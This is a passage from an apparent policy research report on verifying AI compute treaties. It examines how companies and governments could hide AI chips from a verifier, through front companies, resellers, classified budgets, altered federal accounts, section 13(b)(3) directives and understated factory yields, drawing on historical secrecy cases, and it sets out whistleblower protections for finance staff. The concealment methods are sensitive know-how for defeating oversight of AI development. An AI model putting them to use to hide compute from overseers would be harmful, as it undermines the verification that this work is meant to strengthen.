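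The consolidation team may be best placed to find this spending. To prepare the accounts, it needs a list of the companies the parent might control, with a written reason for leaving any of them out. For a venture like Hyperion, it has to study the leases, the guarantee and the ownership agreement. But it works in dollars rather than amounts of compute. Meta's accounts, for example, give a single total of $182.88 billion for leases that had not started by the end of March, covering data centres, shared sites and some network equipment.

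An outside auditor may see the connection too, especially at a company that has guaranteed a vehicle's debts. Broadcom's auditor has good reason to ask what the TPUs are worth, because Broadcom could lose up to about $30 billion on them. Google has made similar guarantees to help crypto-mining companies finance data centres. The Decoder reports that these could cost Google up to $44 billion if every tenant defaulted, although its balance sheet shows a liability of only $815 million. An auditor testing that figure would have to look at the projects behind it.

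An internal auditor with access to the declaration could check it against the consolidation team's list. Every company on the list that owns, houses or leases AI chips should appear in the declaration or have a recorded reason for its absence. This check does not require an estimate of chip prices, but it would miss a company in which the parent had no recorded interest, such as a front run by a friendly supplier.

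### Resellers and front companies in chip exports

A chain of resellers divides the records among companies that do not share an owner, and each seller may know only the next buyer. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia may sell to one of a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro or Arrow Electronics, which usually work through smaller resellers.

Under American export rules, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what happens after a resale only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They cannot avoid knowledge by refusing to look, and warning signs in a transaction oblige them to ask questions. A credit controller who records that a customer has no data centre could therefore change the seller's legal position.

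Avellar and Grunewald suggest that sellers search company filings for hidden links between a buyer and restricted organisations. They rate these checks as medium in effectiveness and note that the checks are for use before a sale, not for monitoring chips afterwards. They also suggest comparing a buyer's stated use for the chips with its usual business, but rate that method as low in effectiveness.

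Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, illustrates what a search of accounts might show. The $2.5 billion of servers it allegedly bought would draw roughly 110 megawatts before cooling, at the prices and power figures used earlier, whether they contained H100s or GB200s. Running them for a year at $60 per megawatt-hour would cost almost $60 million. A company that used the servers should therefore have had very large electricity or hosting bills, and probably income from customers too. If its accounts showed neither, a seller would have had good reason to ask why.

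That would not have proved smuggling. The servers might have been waiting for a data centre to open, and a reseller that bought them for stock would have no large electricity bill either. The accounts could also have been false, as some of Company-1's other records allegedly were.

### The Lohmann affair

In 1927 the finances of a failing film company exposed part of a secret German rearmament programme. The Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from having submarines and military aircraft. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair* recounts that from early 1923 Captain Walther Lohmann of the navy's transport division controlled the "black" funds that paid for forbidden work. The funds totalled about $30 million, mostly from the sale of scrapped warships.

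Lohmann paid for aircraft prototypes, pilot training and a submarine design bureau in the Netherlands. The bureau kept in touch with the navy through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz. Most of the money passed through the Berliner Bankverein, a Berlin bank in which he bought a controlling interest in 1925. Lohmann chose the one inspector who audited the funds, and that inspector could check the bookkeeping but not question what the money was for.

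As the funds ran down, Lohmann tried to refill them through business. He set up a company to sell bacon to the British, but it went bankrupt. He also put more than $2.5 million, in five grants, into the Phoebus Film Company, whose own capital was about $1 million. He told his superiors about one of the grants. For two of the others, he signed loan guarantees himself in the name of the German state.

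Phoebus kept losing money, and in 1927 it did not hold its annual shareholders' meeting or publish a financial report. Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the Berliner Tageblatt, already suspected that the company had official support. He then met a former director named Isenburg, who had resigned in disgust the year before and knew about the guarantees. Wenkel checked the story independently and published it on 8 and 9 August.

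The articles exposed the navy's loans but not the treaty breach. Wenkel thought the navy was trying to strengthen the political right. He also reported Lohmann's connection with the Bankverein. This could have exposed most of the secret programme if anyone had pursued it, because the bank had handled the money for the other projects too. Some of the bank's private shareholders were already angry about losses from ventures such as the bacon company, and the government feared they would talk to the press.

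To prevent that, the cabinet quickly pressured the newspaper, asked party leaders to keep quiet and retired Lohmann without a court martial. In parliament, a Communist deputy correctly said that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain, but he added wild claims about a capitalist plot against the Soviet Union, and the main newspapers ignored him. Other journalists had reason to be careful, because pacifist journalists who reported illegal rearmament in those years faced treason charges (Tscheu 2026, *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*).

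Foreign newspapers missed the breach as well. The CIA article suggests that British and French leaders probably chose to ignore the affair, although its author had not seen their diplomatic reports. The evidence forced out a defence minister and the head of the navy but led to no action under the treaty.

A secret AI programme that relied on commercial companies would face a similar risk. If one of these companies could not pay its debts, creditors, liquidators and journalists would want to know who had guaranteed the debts. They might identify the guarantor without learning what else it had paid for, so an investigator would have to follow its other payments to find undeclared chips.

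Germany's secret rearmament continued after the Lohmann scandal. An outline of a German naval history, in the Nuremberg trial transcript reproduced by PHDN, describes the earlier work as "behind the back of the Reich Government". After the scandal, the government tacitly approved the work, but parliament still did not know about it. The finance minister and the president of the state audit office joined the heads of the army and navy on a commission that approved the secret projects. Spending on them rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933.

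## Secret government budgets

A government does not need a front company to hide AI chips from a verifier, because it makes the rules for its own accounts. Many states already have lawful ways to pay for military and intelligence work without disclosing it. Officials could buy undeclared chips the same way, and the staff who processed the payments would see correct paperwork.

### How a state pays for undisclosed work

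The simplest way to hide spending is to put it under a vague heading. The legislature approves money for something like "other procurement", and only a few people know what it will buy. The published total is still accurate.

A classified annex is a secret schedule attached to a spending law. The published text gives agencies the authority to spend, and the annex gives the amount for each programme. In the United States, legislators can read these annexes in secure rooms. The government publishes yearly totals for the intelligence budget, which came to $106.3 billion in 2024. Buying 40,000 chips at $40,000 each would use 1.5% of that money, far too little for an outsider to notice in the published totals.

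Some agencies can also spend some money without the usual vouchers, the documents that support each payment. Under a 1949 law, the director of the CIA can certify confidential spending, and the signed certificate counts as a sufficient voucher. An ordinary government auditor therefore has no invoice to examine.

Agencies restrict all of these records to people who need to know their contents, and a security clearance alone is not enough. An accountant cleared for top-secret work on one programme may therefore know nothing about the programme in the next office.

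The CIA's *Letter to Lockheed Aircraft Corporation from (Sanitized)*, part of a contract file for the U-2 spy plane, describes a procedure that the agency's director approved in December 1956. The Finance Division gathered covert expenses paid by Treasury cheque in a separate account, and officials periodically listed the amounts for certification. An accountant elsewhere in the division might have seen the account's balance without seeing what the money bought.

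The following table applies these arrangements to a secret purchase of AI chips. Its contents are inferences.

| Accountant's position | What the accountant sees | What the accountant probably cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the programme | Invoices, supplier, quantity, code name | Other secret programmes |
| In the same agency, outside the programme | A lump sum, perhaps under a misleading heading | Supplier and goods |
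| At the supplier | An order, a payment, a delivery address | The final user, if an intermediary placed the order |
| Outside the government | The published total | Whether officials moved money between headings |

An accountant inside a secret programme is better placed to suspect a false declaration than a company's accountant, who usually does not know whether the declaration includes a particular server. If a treaty required the state to list every large cluster, an accountant who handled invoices for 5,000 chips and knew that their existence was secret would have good reason to suspect that the list omitted them. This would not be proof, because a confidential treaty register might include secret sites.

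### Published accounts that officials may alter

In 2018 the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which writes the accounting rules for American federal agencies, gave them permission to alter their published accounts to protect classified information. The Department of Defense had raised the problem two years earlier, as it prepared for its first full audits. FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (2018), usually called SFFAS 56, allows three kinds of change:

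1. An agency may move an amount from one line of its accounts to another without explanation, or omit a disclosure, if its net results and net position stay the same.
2. It may leave out an organisation that belongs in its accounts, and another agency may include that organisation instead. This can change the totals of both.
3. It may make other changes that FASAB permits in separate interpretations, which may themselves be classified.

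Suppose an agency has spent $4 billion on equipment, including $1.6 billion on secret AI servers, and $6 billion on buildings. It could hide the servers by publishing $2.4 billion for equipment and $7.6 billion for buildings. An investigator who calculated the most chips the agency could have bought with its equipment spending, at $40,000 per chip, would get 60,000 instead of 100,000. Adding up the accounts would not expose the change, because the $10 billion total would be correct.

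Every agency must state that accounting standards allow such modifications, but none may reveal whether it has made any. Some of the 17 organisations and individuals who commented on the draft wanted agencies to say when they had made modifications. FASAB refused because readers could then have identified the agencies with secrets and noticed when the changes began. According to FASAB's *Classified Activities*, only people with the right clearance and a need to know can read the classified interpretation.

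Government Executive's *Accounting Board Sides with Secrecy Hawks on Classified Defense Spending* (2018) reported that intelligence agencies and an inspector general disagreed about how many figures to withhold from the public under the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* (2018) objected that the standard let agencies misrepresent what they had spent on particular items, but noted that they must keep separate, accurate accounts for audit in a classified setting.

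The agency tells its cleared auditors whether and how it used the standard, and its classified reports for cleared readers follow the ordinary accounting rules. FASAB dropped a proposed requirement to keep documents reconciling the altered figures with the originals, because it was more detailed than the requirements in other accounting standards. But it still expects agencies to keep enough documentation to support each change. An insider could therefore probably find an accurate record of the servers. A foreign verifier with only the published accounts could not, and would be wrong to treat a mismatch in them as evidence of a treaty breach, since any secret programme could have caused it.

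### Companies that help with secret work

SFFAS 56 applies only to federal agencies. For companies, the relevant provision is section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added through the *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977*. That act also required companies with publicly traded securities to keep reasonably detailed and accurate books, maintain internal controls, and compare their recorded assets with their actual assets at reasonable intervals. Legislators worried that a company helping with secret government work would break these rules if it disguised an entry or withheld information from its accountants.

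The exemption frees a person who cooperates with the head of a national security agency from those duties for acts that the agency head has ordered. The agency head must have authority from the president and issue a specific written directive setting out the facts. The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing. The agency must keep a file of its directives and send a summary to the intelligence committees of both houses every October.

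Accounting Today's *Intelligence director can excuse SEC filings* reported on President George W. Bush's memo letting the director of national intelligence grant these exemptions. It said the exemptions excuse companies from preparing financial statements under normal accounting principles. The law is narrower, because it lifts the duties to keep accurate books and maintain controls but does not mention the other laws against deceiving investors. The agencies do not publish their summaries of these directives, so outsiders cannot tell how often companies receive one.

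A chip maker or cloud company could therefore have a lawful reason for a false entry in its ledger. An asset accountant told to record 2,000 servers as building work could not tell from the entry alone whether the company's managers were committing fraud or the government had ordered a secret project. The directive would settle the question, but the accountant might not have permission to see it.

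### What is known about China

China has published rules on secrecy in budgets and procurement, but has published much less about how officials apply them. Its Budget Law requires governments to publish approved budgets within 20 days, except for matters involving state secrets. The Government Procurement Law does not apply to purchases involving national security and state secrets, and it leaves military procurement to rules made by the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The commission also has its own audit office, so the civilian National Audit Office is not the main check on military spending.

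The nearest published equivalent to section 13(b)(3) is a set of disclosure measures issued in 2008 by the agency that oversees the arms industry. They allow companies that raise money from investors to replace sensitive names with code names or combine secret figures with others before publishing them. If that would still reveal too much, companies can apply to withhold the information. Unlike the American provision, the measures do not excuse a company from keeping accurate internal books.

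No public Chinese rule corresponds to SFFAS 56. This is weak evidence that officials never move money between headings, because a rule allowing this could be secret and the published defence budget has too little detail to check. China has usually divided its defence spending into only three categories: personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. In its 2024 report on the Chinese military, the US Department of Defense estimated that actual spending was 40% to 90% above the announced figure. Spending on many large data centres could be hidden within a range that wide, though part of the difference comes from disagreement about what counts as defence.

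### The Manhattan Project

American officials hid a much larger project, the atomic bomb, from most of Congress during the Second World War. In December 1942, Vannevar Bush, who chaired the committee that oversaw the project, asked President Roosevelt to include at least $315 million for it in his estimates to Congress (Bush, 1942, *Present Status and Future Program*). According to a Department of Energy history, Roosevelt approved $500 million later that month.

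Officials first funded the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had voted for other things, such as the Army Corps of Engineers. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how they obtained $800 million in 1944 under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight of the 531 members of Congress knew what it was for. One senator was invited to the secret briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell his staff. Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill and found no questions about the heading.

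The heading worked, but the size of the project made people suspicious. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that members of Congress were hearing about it from their constituents, since about 120,000 people worked at its sites, and had also heard rumours of waste and expensive housing. Two weeks earlier, Patterson had told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object to giving the project more money.

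Albert Engel, a congressman known for investigating military waste, was less willing to accept this. He threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Two friendlier colleagues suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this because he thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Such a breakdown would confirm that the project was building something enormous without revealing what it was. A similar breakdown for a secret data centre would list land, buildings and electrical equipment separately from the servers. It would reveal much more, because few other projects need that combination.

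Senator Harry Truman also questioned the project's expenses, until Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Engel kept asking until officials let him and a few other congressmen visit the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to Edmondson. A foreign verifier would have much less reason than Truman to accept such assurances from an official.

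By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and at its peak it employed roughly 130,000 people. That is more than 16,000 employees for each legislator who knew in 1944. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the government opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks of the project's classified information. Most employees knew only their own part, so a leak could reveal that a factory existed without revealing the bomb. Legislators who approve a secret AI budget are therefore a small fraction of the people who might disclose it, though they are more likely to know its purpose.

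### The CIA's cheque to Lockheed

The CIA paid for the U-2 from unvouchered funds. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the CIA official Richard Bissell wrote a cheque for $1.25 million on 21 February 1955 and mailed it to the home of Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's chief engineer. The agency was about to sign a $22.5 million contract for 20 aircraft, and Lockheed needed cash to keep working. Lockheed delivered all 20 for $18,977,597, including $1.9 million in profit.

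Few people in Congress knew about the U-2 spy plane program. *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998), the agency's official history, identifies two senators and two representatives whom the CIA director briefed. At Lockheed, Kelly Johnson took his first 25 engineers off other projects without telling their managers why.

The final cost is known to the dollar, which suggests that someone kept careful accounts even though no outside auditor was checking them. A secret programme needs such accounts to pay suppliers the right amount, stay within its budget and notice if a contractor is stealing. An insider in a secret AI programme might therefore have very good records of its chips.

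Ben Rich, who later ran Lockheed's secret projects division, recalls in his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994) that ordinary suppliers sent parts for the U-2 to a fictitious company called C & J Engineering. The local postmaster grew curious about the crates, could not find the company in the telephone directory and had an inspector follow the van that collected the crates. Lockheed's security staff caught the inspector near the factory and made him sign secrecy forms. The postmaster had noticed a mismatch between the deliveries and a public directory, much as Wilkinson did with Danske Bank's payments and the British company register. But the discovery went no further because the government itself was hiding the purchase.

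### Money that overseers lost

Secrecy can also prevent a government from knowing its own finances. Newspapers put the yearly budget of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds American spy satellites, at about $6 billion. In September 1995 the press reported that the NRO had built up more than $1 billion in unspent funds without properly informing its overseers. Tim Weiner of The New York Times put the sum at more than $2 billion in January 1996 and about $4 billion in May. By then the director of central intelligence and the secretary of defense had removed the NRO's two most senior officials.

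Weiner's sources blamed the office's internal secrecy. Its programmes kept separate accounts, and managers let reserves build up when satellites cost less or took longer than planned. Each programme's accountants could have known their own balance without anyone knowing the total. Congress kept approving new money because it did not know how much was left over.

At $40,000 per chip, $4 billion would buy 100,000 AI chips. An agency with that much unspent money could buy a large cluster without asking the legislature for new funds, so a search of new appropriations would not reveal the purchase. The NRO case also affects how investigators should interpret a false declaration, because the official who signs for the whole government might omit a secret cluster that the agency owning it never reported. The signatory would not have falsified the declaration, even though someone in the agency knew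 about the chips.

### The Weltbühne article

In 1929, German parliamentary records helped expose secret military aviation that the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. The Berlin weekly Die Weltbühne published an article by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft engineer and journalist writing under a false name. Most of it criticised the waste of public subsidies for aviation. Near the end, Kreiser cited the minutes of a 1928 session of parliament's budget committee, where a Social Democratic deputy had asked about an unexplained "Department M" at a Berlin airfield.

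Kreiser suggested that the M stood for military. He wrote that the department no longer existed under that name but continued as the test department of an aircraft manufacturer. He also hinted that not all of its aircraft were in Germany, apparently referring to the secret German flying school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union.

A question in a budget committee could not by itself prove any of this. Kreiser understood the question's importance because he knew the aviation industry and could compare the committee's minutes with what he knew about the airfield. Someone studying a government's AI spending would need similar knowledge to recognise that a heading such as "laboratory modernisation" included a large data hall.

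The authorities charged Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, with treason and betraying military secrets. The defence argued that the facts were already known. In November 1931 Germany's highest court, sitting in secret, sentenced both men to 18 months in prison. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served about seven months before an amnesty, but the Nazis arrested him soon after they came to power, and he died in custody in 1938, after receiving the Nobel Peace Prize. The disclosure had little effect on the secret programme. Allied arms inspectors had left Germany in 1927, so none were there to ask to see the airfield.

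### Chinese military tenders

Armed forces sometimes publish evidence of their purchases, because advertising them attracts more bidders and makes corruption harder. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 24 public contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and found that the military had bought them through Chinese intermediaries.

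In January 2024, Reuters reported on later tenders for Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from sale to China. A military body in Wuxi had sought three A100s and later one H100, the A100's successor. The military tenders were heavily redacted, and Reuters could not determine who had won them or what the chips were for.

These records are good evidence that Chinese military units wanted foreign chips and that resellers could supply them, but much weaker evidence of how many the military has. The 97 chips come to about four per contract, which would be well below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s even if every chip were an H100. Officials can also keep a sensitive purchase off the public website, so the published tenders probably over-represent small, routine purchases. Failing to find a tender for 10,000 chips is therefore little evidence that the military hasn't bought them.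 A tender is only a request, so an investigator would need the award notice, delivery record or payment to show that the buyer received anything.

### Whether secret programmes buy traceable chips

Scher and colleagues argue that sales records can give some assurance against secret state projects, because even classified programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This is plausible for chips a state already owns when a treaty begins, because few companies design advanced AI chips, fewer can manufacture them, and chip makers have no reason to hide sales before a treaty exists. The Chinese tenders give the claim limited support, since even military units bought American chips through commercial resellers.

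But "traceable" covers several different situations, and a verifier needs more than the existence of a record somewhere.

| Where the chips come from | Most useful record | How well the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase from a foreign company | The seller's ledger, outside the buyer's control | Well, if the seller's government cooperates |
| Foreign chips bought through resellers or smugglers | The maker's ledger, which shows the first buyer | Partly, because the trail may end before the final user |
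| Domestic design, foreign factory | The factory's production records | Partly, if the customer is correctly named |
| Domestic design and domestic factory | Records under the same government's control | Poorly, without inspectors at the factory |

A secret American programme would buy from American companies, whose sales staff and ledgers are subject to American law. A directive under section 13(b)(3) could let Nvidia disguise the sale in its books. But TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and South Korean companies supply much of their memory. Their records could show that Nvidia had received more parts than its declared sales explained. However, 40,000 missing chips would be only 0.2% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count, and faulty parts or unsold stock could easily explain a difference that small. To find out who had the chips, China would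 need access to Nvidia's sales ledger and some assurance that it was genuine.

A foreign factory's records can hide the real buyer, as they did with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In a 2025 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, Gregory Allen reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, although American rules prohibited it. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The orders had come through other companies, so TSMC's ledger did not show Huawei as the customer. Allen calculated that the dies were enough for about a million Ascend 910C chips, which use two each. A laboratory made the connection by taking apart a Huawei product, but by then Huawei had the dies.

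Chinese factories now make Ascend chips too, which weakens the claim considerably. Huawei's sales records probably exist, but the designer, the factory, the buyer, the bank and the tax office may all be subject to the same government, which could order them to keep the same false figures. A foreign inspector who sampled their ledgers would then find that they agreed.

Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will try to evade verification, and they recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding hidden data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and chips are more directly tied than buildings to the AI work that a treaty would restrict. Hidden data centres may also be hard to detect, and better distributed training methods may let many small sites work together as one large one. Their approach depends on an accurate initial count of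 chips, reliable monitoring of chip factories and preventing smuggling.

If inspectors could not enter the factories, they would have to estimate output in much the same way that outsiders estimate chips from spending:

usable dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

A factory makes many dies at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and yield is the share of dies that work. Suppose a factory processes 20,000 wafers a year with 80 dies on each, and inspectors know only that the yield is between 30% and 50%. The factory could have made between 480,000 and 800,000 usable dies that year. A state that achieved 50% could claim 30% and hide 320,000 dies, enough for 160,000 two-die chips a year, or four times the 40,000 hidden chips in the earlier spending example.

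The factory's production accountants would know the real yield, because they need it to calculate the cost of each chip. They would also see more spending on memory and packaging (assembling dies into finished chips) than the declared output would require. If a state makes its own chips, these accountants may be more useful witnesses than anyone who buys servers.

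## What finance staff may report, and how a report can be checked

A production accountant at a chip factory may know that the state has understated the factory's output without having a duty to report it or protection for doing so. Most finance insiders would lack at least one of these three things.

### Who would see both records

The lawyers who draft a company's chip declaration have to get a number from someone. If they ask the asset accountant, the accountant knows that the register lists 10,000 chips but may never learn that the company declared only 8,000. A treaty could fix this with little extra work by requiring companies to send the final declaration to everyone who supplied a figure for it.

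The chief financial officer is more likely to see both documents. At an American listed company, this officer already certifies the accounts every quarter and would probably review any declaration that could lead to heavy fines. But someone this senior may have approved the falsification, as WorldCom's finance chief did. Internal auditors are more independent, and they could compare the two documents if the board's audit committee added the declaration to their yearly work plan.

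The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists four ways to verify developers' claims: human-led audits, software, hardware and whistleblower protections. It describes the protections as a way for employees to "credibly attest" to their employers' claims. Employees can do this for a declaration only if they have read it.

### Duties to report

Qualified accountants have some duty to act when they suspect a breach of the law. The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants, which professional bodies in many countries apply to their members, has included rules on this since 2017. The rules cover laws that directly affect the accounts, and other laws that are fundamental to the business or carry material penalties. An accountant who suspects a breach must try to understand it and then tell their immediate manager, or the next manager up if the first seems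 to be involved. Directors and senior managers who are accountants must also raise the matter with the board, try to have the breach corrected, and consider whether to tell the external auditor or an outside authority.

The code permits a report to an authority but doesn't require one. For junior accountants, it reserves such reports for exceptional circumstances, and it doesn't permit them where the law forbids disclosure. It also doesn't require accountants to know more law than they need for their job, so an asset accountant who has never heard of the chip register has no duty to check it. Procurement officers and payments clerks often have no accounting qualification, in which case the code doesn't apply to them.

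External auditors of American listed companies have a stricter duty under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. An auditor who learns of a possible illegal act must work out how likely it is that the act occurred and how it could affect the accounts, and must make sure the audit committee knows unless the act is clearly inconsequential. Both duties apply even if the effect on the accounts is immaterial.

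The SEC hears about the act only if it also has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers have failed to deal with it, and that failure is serious enough to affect the auditor's opinion or make the auditor resign. The auditor then reports to the board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the SEC within another business day. A false compute declaration would seldom meet these conditions. For example, at a company with a $5 billion materiality threshold, a $500 million fine for hiding chips would probably oblige the auditor to tell the audit committee but not the SEC.

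Both sets of rules apply only if the false declaration breaks domestic law. A treaty binds states, and section 10A defines an illegal act as a breach of a law or of a rule with the force of law. If the United States joined a treaty but never passed a law on declarations, a company could give a false figure without breaking any AI law. It might still commit the general offence of knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency, which carries up to five years in prison. That offence less clearly covers a statement made directly to an international body.

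The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by requiring its members to criminalise what it prohibits. An AI treaty could require members to criminalise false declarations. But a government that ordered a false declaration would be unlikely to treat the company's part in it as an offence, and the accountants' duty to report would probably disappear too.

### Protection in California

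California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its special protections are for "covered employees", defined in FindLaw's text of the law as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by a model that its developer can no longer control, and harm from the theft of a model. Procurement officers, payments clerks and asset accountants are therefore very unlikely to be covered, but an internal auditor who tests the company's precautions against such incidents might be.

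LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the definition of a covered employee ambiguous and says courts may have to settle it. On a broad reading, it could include everyone who works on information security. Covered employees can report a danger that breaks no law only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Even a covered employee would struggle to show that 2,000 undeclared chips posed such a danger.

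Finance staff have a better route under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. SB 53 preserves these rights for employees whom its own protections do not cover, including the right to report breaches of SB 53 itself. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that the final wording excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff. That is a fair criticism of the rules on catastrophic danger, but those staff can still report a breach of the law under section 1102.5.

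SB 53 doesn't require anyone to declare chips, but the hidden training run in the earlier spending example used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough on its own to make the company a frontier developer. If the company also had revenue above $500 million, it would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An accountant who found the hidden run could therefore report the missing plan as a breach of SB 53, and reveal the chips in the process.

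The general law has gaps too. According to LawAI, it doesn't protect contractors, so it might not cover someone who processes a developer's invoices for an outsourcing firm. It protects reports to a "government or law enforcement agency" and testimony to a public body holding an inquiry, and a court might have to decide whether an international verifier counts as either. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer. Lawsuits are a stronger deterrent because employees can claim damages. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

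### Protection in the European Union

Under the AI Act's timetable, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. It also covers contractors, suppliers' staff, former employees and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. An accountant at a European developer, or at a cloud company that supplies one, would therefore not need a safety role to qualify.

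Finance staff could report a developer that had failed to notify the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. A cloud accountant could notice a bill that large for a single project, but could not tell from the bill alone whether it was for training. The AI Act has no chip register, so the directive would cover a false chip count only if the EU passed a further law or the count concealed a breach of the Act.

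### The American bill and the SEC's awards

The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees of AI companies, as well as contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it as covering breaches of federal laws on AI, security failures that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and failures to deal with a specific danger to the public. It would apply equally to employees in safety and in accounts payable. If federal law required compute declarations, a procurement officer who reported a false one would probably qualify for protection.

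Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But the watchdog group POGO reported on 18 September that the Senate's 50–46 vote was not enough to bring its version of the defence bill to the floor. Negotiators from the two chambers could still add the protections. If they don't, and the whistleblower bill doesn't pass separately before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

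Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's protections. It would move state laws on frontier AI safety to the federal level, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December the bill's Democratic author was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. That version would be much less likely to remove protections employees already have.

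Protection from dismissal may not be enough for employees with a lot of money at stake. Sayidali and colleagues describe how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Finance staff who own shares in their employer have a further reason to stay silent, because the shares might fall if the verifier found undeclared chips.

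People who report breaches of securities law to the SEC can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in a case worth more than $1 million. Wasil and colleagues give the example of Merrill Lynch, an American bank that misused customers' money. It settled for $415 million, and three whistleblowers received $83 million.

Ordinary accountants and procurement officers can qualify for whistleblower awards. Internal auditors and compliance staff usually have to report inside the company first and wait 120 days, unless investors face substantial financial harm or the company is obstructing an investigation. External auditors are largely excluded from awards for what they learn during a client's required audit. These rules discourage auditors from holding back findings they are paid to report, but they also exclude some of the people best able to recognise a mismatch between a company's records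 and its compute declarations.

The larger obstacle is that a false compute declaration is not in itself a breach of securities law. An accountant who reported that the company had recorded servers as building work might earn an award, because the books would be false. If the company kept accurate books and lied only to the verifier, the accountant would get no award unless the company had also misled investors. The Grassley bill offers no awards either, so a treaty meant to reward finance insiders would need its own fund.

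### Staff in secret programmes

A cleared accountant in a defence programme may be the only finance insider who recognises the false declaration, but has the least freedom to report it. American intelligence staff can take classified concerns to an inspector general and, through set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. The committees may already know about the programme and have approved its budget. Giving the programme's invoices to a foreign inspector could be espionage, which is punishable by up to life imprisonment or death. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 provides no public-interest defence. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. In China, giving state secrets to foreign organisations is punishable by long prison sentences, or by death in the gravest cases.

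A treaty could require members to exempt reports to the verifier from their secrecy laws. This would help an employee whose government intended to comply but had not noticed that one agency was cheating. But a government that had ordered the deception could still punish the employee on another pretext.

Wasil and colleagues recognise that a determined state may stop its staff from contacting a verifier, and suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. If inspectors spoke to 30 people at every site, including buyers and accountants, a private conversation with one of them would attract little attention. But inspectors could interview staff only at sites they knew about, and an accountant for an undeclared hall might work elsewhere.

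### Testing a leaked record

Suppose an employee gives the verifier an invoice for 250 eight-chip servers at $248,000 each, or $62 million in total. The verifier can first check whether the invoice is consistent with itself and with public information. The total should be right, the supplier should have been selling that model on that date, and the order number should fit the sequence of the company's other orders.

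A leaked asset register is harder to forge because thousands of entries have to agree. For example, a server that cost $248,000 and is expected to last five years should show $74,400 of depreciation and $173,600 of remaining value after 18 months in use. The company's published accounts provide another check if they are detailed enough to compare with the register's total.

Serial numbers connect the paperwork to particular machines. The manufacturer can confirm whether it issued them, for which model and to which buyer. This check would probably catch invented numbers but might miss numbers copied from real chips in another building. Server builders often record which chips they put into each machine, so a forger might also need the right eight chip numbers for each server.

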